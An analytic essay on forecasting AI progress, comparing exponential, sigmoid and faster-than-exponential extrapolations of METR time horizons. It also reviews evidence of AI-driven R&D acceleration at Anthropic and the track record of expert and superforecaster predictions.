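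The sigmoid's apparent advantage over METR's exponential, a mean squared error of 27 against 340, depends almost entirely on recent models because Ge and colleagues measured the errors in minutes. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 20% adds about 1,200 to the total squared error, while missing an early GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by a factor of two adds at most 29. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 miss would be larger, at one doubling against about a quarter of a doubling.

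Refitting the sigmoid to METR's published horizons, with errors measured in minutes, shows how little the early models affect the fit. The refitted curve puts the horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, at less than a thousandth of a second, whereas METR estimated about two seconds. That error is more than ten doublings but only 0.03 minutes. The test also compared the curves by their errors in minutes, which METR's exponential was never meant to minimise because METR fitted it to logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

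### Why early data can't fix a ceiling

Well before the inflection point, the sigmoid is almost exactly the exponential *L* × *e*^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)). Doubling the ceiling *L* and moving the inflection point *t*₀ later by one doubling time leaves this exponential unchanged, so we can't use the early data to tell the two curves apart.

Suppose two sigmoids start out along the same exponential, but one levels off at 100 hours and the other at 1,000. When the exponential reaches one hour, the sigmoids are at 59.4 and 59.9 minutes. When it reaches ten hours, they are at 9.1 and 9.9 hours. That 9% gap would be too small to detect, because the upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR says it does not use a logistic curve because small changes in early data can produce wildly different ceilings.

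This argument cuts both ways. If early data can't locate a ceiling, they can't show that there isn't one nearby either.

### Two waves instead of one

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which two technologies multiply each other. With *b* for the ability of the base model, *r* for the contribution of reasoning, and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ for constants:

*h* = *γ*₁ × *b* × (1 + *γ*₂ × *r*)

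Both *b* and *r* follow sigmoids over time, and *r* applies only to models trained to reason. Suppose base models level off at a horizon of ten minutes, and reasoning eventually multiplies that by 40. The horizon then levels off at 400 minutes, unless somebody invents a third technology. Before that, the combined growth can look like a single exponential, because the gains from reasoning speed up as those from base models slow down.

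The fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

Both forecasts were too low even before they diverged. METR's original trend, started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, gives about five hours for July 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already reached more than twice that in February. Both components were at or past their halfway points by mid-2026, so each could at most double again, and the two-wave plateau would be below about 20 hours. METR can't measure horizons reliably above 16 hours on its older tasks, so those tasks couldn't show a plateau at that level. In its November 2026 update, METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Four months is a short test of a plateau that was due to begin in July,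 but the levels these curves predicted are no longer credible.

The reasoning behind the two-wave model has held up better than its numbers. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered sigmoids grows roughly exponentially, then stops growing after the last inflection point. On a logarithmic scale, its growth slows as each component matures. For example, if three technologies each add one doubling a year, growth falls from three doublings a year to two, then one, then none as they mature in turn. Growth keeps its pace only if new technologies arrive on time, so extending METR's line means forecasting that they will. That forecast is reasonable given the record so far, but the record can't guarantee it. The record also doesn't justify a date for the plateau, because two waves are too few to show how often new ones come.

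### Seven months, then 4.3, then 3.6

METR's headline doubling time has fallen from seven months in March 2025 to 4.3 months in January 2026 and 3.6 months in November 2026. It looks as if progress has sped up twice in less than two years. But METR also changed its tasks and the period it measured, and the January figures are detailed enough to separate these changes:

| Change, in order | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
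|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, from 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 1.7 |
| Add models released later in 2025 | 196 days | 1.9 |
| Start in 2023 instead of 2019 | 165 days | 2.2 |
| Use the new task suite | 131 days | 2.8 |

New models account for only about an eighth of the increase in doublings per year. The rest comes from the later start date and the new tasks, but it can't be divided cleanly between them because the split depends on which change is made first. In the order shown, the new tasks contribute the most. But METR found that the new tasks left the doubling time since 2019 unchanged at 196 days, so if the tasks change first, the later start date accounts for everything the new models don't.

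An even later starting date gives even faster growth. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 days, or 2.9 months, on the new ones. The November figure from Kinniment and colleagues, 3.6 months, means slower growth than the 2.9-month figure. It isn't directly comparable, because it comes from new models and a suite with much longer tasks, but the fall from 4.3 to 3.6 months is poor evidence that progress sped up during 2026.

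The evidence for a speed-up some time around 2024 is better. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days on the new tasks since 2023, and 162 to 223 days on the old tasks since 2019. The two intervals don't overlap, although choosing a start date after seeing the data makes such a difference easier to find. The easy stretch between two-minute and 30-minute tasks can't explain much of the speed-up either, because METR's published horizons closely follow the plain ability score that Nguyen and Fithian calculated without using hours. The ECI sped up at about the same time, but changes in its tests may have contributed.

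If progress did speed up in 2024, the cause may have been temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, argued that developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and could no longer multiply it so easily once it took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. It therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time sometime in 2027. This slowdown forecast is better than one read off a sigmoid because it gives a cause that researchers can check. The November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of the slowdown yet.

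The assumed doubling time has a large effect on forecast dates. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and a one-month horizon (167 hours) is 3.8 doublings beyond that. The horizon would reach one month in April 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in about April 2028 if each takes seven. Both dates are well before autumn 2029, the central date in METR's original forecast.

### Curves that reach infinity

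Some forecasters think doubling times will keep shrinking. The best-known example is the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. One of the forecast's methods started from METR's time horizons and gave roughly equal weight to steady exponential growth and a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

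If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings on this curve take:

*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The total never exceeds 10*T*, however large *n* becomes. If the first doubling takes six months, the horizon becomes infinite after five years. The two curves are hard to tell apart at first, because the first four doublings take 21 months, compared with 24 at a constant rate. Eight doublings take 34 months instead of 48, and sixteen take 49 instead of 96.

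An AI that could do a task of any length would have an infinite horizon by definition, so the idea is less absurd than it sounds. The later doublings may require fewer new skills than the early ones, since a person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one. In the scenario, AI also speeds up AI research, which would shorten the doublings further.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized the model in June 2025, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One objection is that the formula's date of infinity depends on how long the current doubling takes, not on the current horizon. If today's AI could do only one-second tasks, the curve would still reach infinity after 10*T* months. The current horizon therefore has little effect on the forecast's end date, even though it seems to anchor the forecast. titotal also showed that the curves fitted METR's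 past data poorly when extended backwards, and argued that there was no good evidence for the 10%.

The authors accepted some of the criticisms and corrected their model. In December 2025 they replaced it with a new one, which put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. They attributed most of the delay to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. They still allowed for faster-than-exponential growth, and their later forecasts still show a fairly rapid approach to superintelligence, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

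Recent data count against a 10% reduction per doubling over the past three years. Suppose the horizon was doubling every four months at the start of 2024 and each doubling then took 10% less time than the one before. By November 2026 there would have been 19 doublings, averaging under two months each. METR's estimates of 2.9 and 3.6 months are well above that. But with a 3% reduction per doubling, the average would be 3.5 months, which fits METR's figures as well as a constant rate does. Even with a 3% reduction, the horizon would become infinite about 11 years after the start of 2024.

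### What METR found inside Anthropic

If AI is already speeding up AI research, that is a reason to expect doubling times to keep getting shorter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to find out whether it is. METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training data and measures of research efficiency, and held about 15 interviews.

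The main public evidence of a speed-up is that Anthropic's version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The data included models that Anthropic had not released. An earlier company estimate that left out some of these models was 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the statistical error in one analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. When METR added models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, so part of the rise was their scores catching up. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models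 less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case the rise in its scores may be the better guide to real progress.

OpenAI's figures also suggest a smaller change across the industry. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that progress on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. The first rate is only 17% higher, although the two indices and periods differ.

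The philosopher Toby Ord has a different explanation for part of the rise. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such a run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, he finds growth only 1.4 times as fast as before. *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* converts the index scores to time horizons and finds 2.9 doublings in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which would take the horizon from 12 hours to 87. A single gain that large early in a one-year record can make the whole year look steeper.

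The estimate of 1.9 is a ratio, so it depends just as much on the speed of the earlier period. METR lists an unusually low growth rate in 2023–2025 among the reasons it may have overestimated the speed-up. If Anthropic's normal pace was 30% higher than its measured pace in those years, the true acceleration is about 1.5. On the other hand, METR notes that some growth rates seem to have risen further very recently, and that the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

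### How much of it is AI?

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Taken literally, that means Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and 1.9 times as fast with it. The timing fits this guess, because the acceleration began around the time Claude could first write code unaided for hours. In informal Slack polls, some Anthropic staff also estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and one person's speed doesn't translate directly into the company's.

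METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but training is only one use of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

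If AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles its compute to match, progress is twice as fast. With the extra labour alone, it would be only 1.46 times as fast, so on this view AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. The argument depends on how much Anthropic expanded its research compute. Tadepalli doesn't dispute the acceleration itself. He had tried to cast doubt on it with public data but, according to Rodriguez, ended up convinced that it was real.

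The cause of the acceleration matters for forecasting. If better AI leads to faster research, the acceleration could reinforce itself. If much of the acceleration came from spending on experiments, it has the same financial limits as the rest of AI spending.

Nobody outside the two organisations can settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the index scores were just the part of the evidence that Anthropic let METR publish, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. He may well be right, but then outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR says the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its team disagreed about them.

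Anthropic has committed to extra precautions if AI makes progress twice as fast as before. In August 2026 it reported a speed-up of less than two, but METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. With an interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, the scores can't show whether the speed-up has reached two, so a safety rule that depends on an exact growth rate needs to allow for this uncertainty.

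Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The arithmetic resembles that of *AI 2027*. Anthropic has just made, in 12 months, progress that would have taken two years at the old pace. If the next two years' worth took six months, the two years' worth after that took three months, and so on, the infinite series would add up to another 12 months.

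One measured acceleration can't show that acceleration compounds. That would take at least two, both reliably estimated. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and wasn't confident.

The same scenario can look too slow or too fast, depending on the measure. *AI 2027* predicted that research would reach twice its earlier speed in early 2027, so going by METR's estimate, Anthropic is a few months ahead of schedule. Naam compares the scenario with the tasks that AI agents complete at OpenAI and finds that the agents are far behind it and falling further behind.

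### Forecasts made from past dates

Hindcasts and old forecasts test these curves more fairly than how well they fit the data. So far, forecasts of general capability have mostly erred in one direction.

In September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, almost all the ECI data came from before or just after the change of pace that Epoch AI later dated to April 2024. Someone who extended the older trend would have predicted around seven or eight points a year, but the actual rate was about 14. After two years the forecast would have been about 13 points too low. At roughly five points per doubling of the time horizon, that is an error of 2.6 doublings, or a factor of six. Extending a straight line through the combined score in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* carries the same risk, because the method makes tests comparable but can't reveal a change of pace in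 advance.

METR's original trend also gave too low a prediction. Extended from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, it predicts 2.6 hours for February 2026, but Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours. If yearly noise is 0.6 doublings and the record contains six yearly changes, the random-walk method gives a 95% interval of about 45 minutes to nine hours. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 is above that interval, although the measurement's uncertainty range extends down to five hours, which is within it.

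Ajeya Cotra had a similar experience in early 2026. The older trend, extended from Opus 4.5's five hours, implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

Forecasts of individual benchmarks have been less one-sided. Pimpale and colleagues tested their six methods on 38 language models, then used the one based on release dates and ratings to predict scores for the start of 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they predicted 87% for the best agents, but the highest score was about 81%, from Claude Opus 4.5. They also predicted 54% for agents built with little effort to improve the model's performance, but Opus 4.5 scored 74% with a deliberately minimal agent program. They had warned that their method left out recent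 gains from using more computation per answer. That could explain why the 54% forecast was too low, but not why the 87% forecast was too high.

Because these examples overlap in time and share one large surprise, the success of reasoning models, they count as roughly one piece of evidence that trend forecasts run low. Adding a permanent upward correction would therefore be a mistake. In September 2024, the growth baseline was still much better than a forecast of no change or an early plateau.

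### How long it would take to know

New data will separate the possible curves at very different speeds. Suppose the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, the yearly noise is 0.6 doublings, and a forecaster wants a test with an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level. The table shows how much new data it would take to distinguish this steady growth from each alternative:

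| Alternative to doubling every 3.6 months | New data needed |
|---|---|
| Growth stops completely | 3 months |
| Growth slows to one doubling every 7 months | 13 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 20 months |
| Each doubling takes 3% less time than the last | 4 years |
| One doubling every 4.3 months | Nearly 10 years |

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the forecaster knows exactly when the change began and can measure new models accurately. If a developer releases no major model for three months, that is little evidence that progress has stopped. The longest waits depend on how noisy progress is. If the noise were half as large, distinguishing 3.6 months from 4.3 would take two and a half years instead of nearly ten.

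A complete stop or a return to the seven-month trend should therefore become visible during 2027, provided that METR's tasks stay hard enough to measure the best models. Acceleration of 10% per doubling should be detectable by the second half of 2028, but by then the horizon would already be about two doublings ahead of the steady trend. A forecaster who waits for a statistically convincing break would learn of it too late to be much help to people who had to prepare. Until then, it makes sense to use the recent rate for the central forecast and to give real probability both to the older seven-month rate and to further acceleration.

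## Does expert judgement improve on the trend?

Forecasters have to use judgement to decide how much probability to give the recent growth rate, the older one and further acceleration, because the historical record doesn't settle it. Studies of company sales forecasts suggest that judgement helps when people know something specific that the data leave out, and often makes forecasts worse when they don't. People forecasting AI progress have a much shorter track record. So far they have not clearly beaten simple extrapolation, and some of their worst errors came from expecting a trend to change too soon.

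### Where judgement comes in

Any extrapolation depends on someone's choice of series, starting date and curve. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now looks at revenue and "coding uplift" as well as time horizons. Coding uplift is how many times faster people write software with AI than without it. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of current uplift is 2, and the part above 1 doubles every five months. He treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 delays every later milestone by 23 months, and starting from 4 brings each one forward by eight months, so the choice of this one input can move a forecast date by two and a half years.

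Experts can also adjust an extrapolated forecast, for example by adding six months because a data center is behind schedule. Or they can ignore the trend and name a date, as people do in surveys. The best evidence is about adjustments, because many companies adjust their sales forecasts every month and keep both the original and adjusted versions.

### Which sales adjustments helped

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts at three manufacturers (of drugs, food and cleaning products) and a retailer. Software forecast the sales of each product, and staff then changed the forecasts they disagreed with. Staff at the manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts, according to *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006).

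The manufacturers' adjustments lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments helped most, while small ones made little difference and sometimes made the forecast worse. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because a large change takes courage, so people make one only when they have reliable information about a coming event. Forecasters seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were still doing their job.

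Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, as sales turned out lower than the software had predicted. If the manufacturers had made only downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by over 20 points. The error measure exaggerates this difference, since a forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100% of actual sales, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. But median errors, which a few huge misses can't distort, showed the same pattern. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged.

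At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. The staff were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, not how much they would probably sell. AI forecasts can be ambiguous in the same way. Someone who says that governments should be ready for automated AI research by 2028 may think 2032 is the more likely date.

More recently, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that judgmental adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. In a talk on this work, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) said that forecasters made poor use of relevant information and seemed to respond to irrelevant factors.

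People are very good at finding explanations for random movements. Fildes and Goodwin retell how the price of US government bonds rose in December 2003 after the capture of Saddam Hussein, then fell half an hour later. Bloomberg News gave the capture as the reason both times. The OTexts forecasting textbook section *Judgmental adjustments* therefore advises against adjusting a forecast for a pattern that the statistical model seems to have missed, and recommends adjusting only when there is significant extra information or strong evidence of a need.

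Experts have good reason to adjust an AI forecast when they know something that the series of past scores doesn't already reflect, such as that a laboratory has postponed its next large training run. A feeling that the last three models were disappointing isn't a good reason, because their scores are already in the series.

### Expecting the curve to bend

People tend to flatten a line when they extend it by eye. Fildes and colleagues describe this as a consistent finding in experiments, stronger for falling lines than for rising ones. Two international organisations have made similar errors with real trends.

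The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes energy projections every year. Its outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar power in 2015, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article from Greenpeace's newsroom, Unearthed. The world added 50 gigawatts. Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest data, but projected that yearly installations would stay at about that level. A forecast made this way in 2015 would have been too low by a factor of 12 in 2024, when the world installed 593 gigawatts.

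That 2024 figure comes from Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, who describe in pv magazine their study of three decades of IEA outlooks. They found that the agency's projections of total energy demand, which changes slowly, were largely accurate. The IEA did badly on a quantity that was growing exponentially.

The IEA's main scenario assumed that governments would keep their current policies, so it wasn't strictly a forecast, but Koomey doubts that this explains why it showed flat annual solar additions. Solar panels have become 20–25% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. If the world has 500 gigawatts and adds 100 a year for two decades, cumulative production doubles 2.3 times and panels become 40–49% cheaper. Flat additions would mean that people buy no more panels per year despite the lower price. Koomey suspects that the IEA's model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar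 power a grid could take.

The IEA has since revised its forecasts sharply upwards. *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* (Gabbatiss, 2022) reports one such revision. But in the agency's 2025 outlook, solar additions average 540 to 650 gigawatts a year until 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The agency is again forecasting that additions will stay roughly flat, near their 2024 level, though this time it may be right.

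The second case, from Scott Alexander's list in Astral Codex Ten, is the United Nations' repeated prediction that falling birth rates were about to level off. South Korea's rate may finally have flattened in 2025, but Chile's and Colombia's were still falling. Even a lasting flattening would be little evidence of forecasting skill, because a forecaster who predicts one every year will eventually be right.

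### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters of AI progress made a similar mistake in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy on earlier forecasting questions. They worked in teams on questions about threats to humanity, and had incentives both to be accurate and to persuade one another.

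Superforecasters and experts in the tournament estimated how much the computing for the largest AI training run would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. From their answers, Rose Hadshar and the institute calculated that the superforecasters expected the cost to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and the experts by 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch AI, which extrapolated past spending, used a range of 34% to 91%, but it had the advantage of research published after the tournament closed.

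Actual growth has been much closer to Epoch's range. Cottier and colleagues' estimate for the years since 2016, 2.4-fold or 140% a year, is above the top of that range. Growth since 2023 may have been slower. Epoch put that year's largest training run at $60 million. If Nesov's estimate for Claude Fable 5 is about right, training it would have cost around $420 million at $2 per chip-hour, which would mean growth of 91% a year. Even a run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, would mean growth of 32% a year.

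The superforecasters' rate is an average up to 2050, so it leaves some room for fast growth followed by a plateau, but not much. Their median for 2024 was $35 million, less than Epoch thought a developer had already spent in 2023. At 11% growth a year, that becomes about $530 million in 2050, only a quarter more than the estimated cost of Fable 5.

The teams' reasons sounded sensible. Some wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years, that Meta and Google were cutting back, and that a shortage of text would keep models small. One team cited an argument from AI Impacts that the compute trend could last only a few more years, as Carey had calculated in 2018. Another suggested that researchers had been showing off and that companies were "about to come to their senses". On the other side, some forecasters pointed to rich companies competing to sell AI products. This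 argument was also speculative, but it turned out to be right.

Errors like this can move a long-range forecast by decades. Hadshar put the forecasters' numbers into an Epoch model that estimates when AI will make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The median date was 2036 with Epoch's own inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Spending growth was the largest cause of the gap. The superforecasters' inputs also gave a 53% chance of such growth by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly, they put the chance at 3.75%. They may have distrusted the model, but a panel's forecast evidently depends a lot on whether one asks about the inputs or the outcome.

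By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI. Across four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For one of these outcomes, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

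The same people were too optimistic about some climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So experts don't always underestimate technology. Carbon removal had barely begun, so they had little more than hopes and plans to base their forecasts on.

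Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI tests, though, predicting no change would have been a very poor strategy.

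### One year ahead

Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores predictions that 421 people made around the end of 2024 about the end of 2025. Most had followed AI closely, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
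| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified are less impressive than they look, because some respondents already knew how OpenAI's o3 model had done on them. OpenAI announced its scores of 24% and 72%, respectively, soon after the survey opened. The forecast for Cybench was too low because many respondents reasoned, plausibly, that developers wouldn't want to publish high scores on a hacking test.

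The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple. Even from a corrected start of $6.4 billion, tripling would have given only $19 billion, which is still far too low. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate overall than people who expected it later. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes, which doesn't tell us whether a simple trend would have done better.

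### Cotra and Greenblatt check their own forecasts

Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey. She explains on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

One of her new predictions in January 2026 can be compared directly with the trend. Her median time horizon for the end of the year was 24 hours, slightly above the older trend's 20, because she thought progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she guessed over 100 hours instead.

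Cotra had a good reason to make a large adjustment to the trend. She adjusted it in the right direction, but only by about 0.3 doublings. Applying METR's doubling time of 3.6 months to Opus 4.6's horizon gives a horizon of around 80 hours for December. If that is about right, the trend was two doublings too low and her forecast was 1.7 doublings too low.

In August she checked ten other predictions, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), and estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. In mathematics, AI was far ahead of her expectations. She had given it about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems got a perfect score. Progress in logistics was roughly on schedule. She had given AI about a 20% chance of being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and it was still nowhere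 near doing so. Cotra points out that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the opposite mistake. He had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, with time horizons perhaps reaching eight hours by August, because developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5, the best model at that point, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that progress had been faster than the historical average but slower than he had expected. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and predicted that time horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years.

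At that rate, the horizon would have been just under five hours six months later, when Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Models had reached eight hours roughly half a year late. In 2026, Greenblatt raised the probability for the same date to just under 30% in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had identified a real cause of faster progress, but he got the timing wrong and then lost some confidence in it shortly before the jump.

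### Tasks with no trend to extend

Trend extrapolation can't predict when AI will learn to do something at which every current model scores zero. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks that AI already does with some competence, while reasoning from first principles is much better for the rest. He thinks most of AI's future economic value will come from tasks it can't do yet.

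His evidence is a series of failed predictions. In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only those tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules. Later in the decade, many people thought AI would simply get better at prediction. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could do. It left out programming, mathematics and answering questions, which were among AI's most important abilities by 2025.

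These examples support Erdil's point about new abilities, but they are failures of expert opinion about which tasks would resemble the ones AI could already do, not failures of fitted trends. Forecasters would now have to rely on the same kind of judgement.

Erdil's own method starts from the human brain, which proves that certain abilities are possible with a known amount of computation. What developers lack is an equally good learning algorithm. He assumes that finding one will take somewhere between the computation they have already spent, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. If every power of ten in between is equally likely and total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of the 15 powers:

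3 / 15 = 20%

He halves this to allow for errors in the model, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, and then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher. The calculation gives a probability, which a trend can't, but that probability depends on the upper limit. Lowering the limit from 10⁴⁵ to 10³⁶ raises the unhalved figure from 20% to 50%, and hindcasting can't show which limit is right.

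Judgement is more reliable when it concerns a specific cause. An engineer may know that a power station will open late, or that a new training method works in small experiments, before either affects any benchmark. Knowledge like this made the large sales adjustments useful. Greenblatt's experience suggests that experts may identify such a cause correctly and still be wrong by six months or more about when it will matter, which is a large error for a series that doubles every few months.

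### Why experts can be wrong together

Averaging many opinions works best when people make different mistakes, but experts have reasons to make the same ones, including concern for their reputations. Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting that a cost will fall 80% in ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that much. Being wrong alone hurts a forecaster's reputation more than being wrong along with everyone else. The research firm BloombergNEF's early-year solar forecasts have been about 10% too low on average since 2011, according to pv magazine, which says that forecasters try hard to appear measured.

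80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of experts and finds that all of them have shortened their estimates of the time until AGI in recent years. The groups may be herding, or they may all have noticed the same rapid progress. Either way, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent groups would be.

Money can bias forecasts too. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting*, Greenblatt wrote that he believed it was the only AI company with an official date. A company that needs investors benefits if people believe such a forecast, much as the manufacturers' sales departments benefited from high sales forecasts. But Anthropic's staff also see unreleased models, so it makes more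 sense for outsiders to ask what evidence the forecast rests on than to assume the company is exaggerating.

Slow feedback makes these biases hard to correct. A sales forecaster finds out within a month whether an adjustment worked, but the next large group of XPT questions won't resolve until 2030. In the meantime, accuracy on short-range questions doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so the more accurate forecasters didn't tend toward higher or lower estimates.

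### What a 2026 panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked them when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as an affordable AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

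The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Both dates assume that it happens before 2100, which the median forecaster in each group thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), reaching 50% in the late 2050s.

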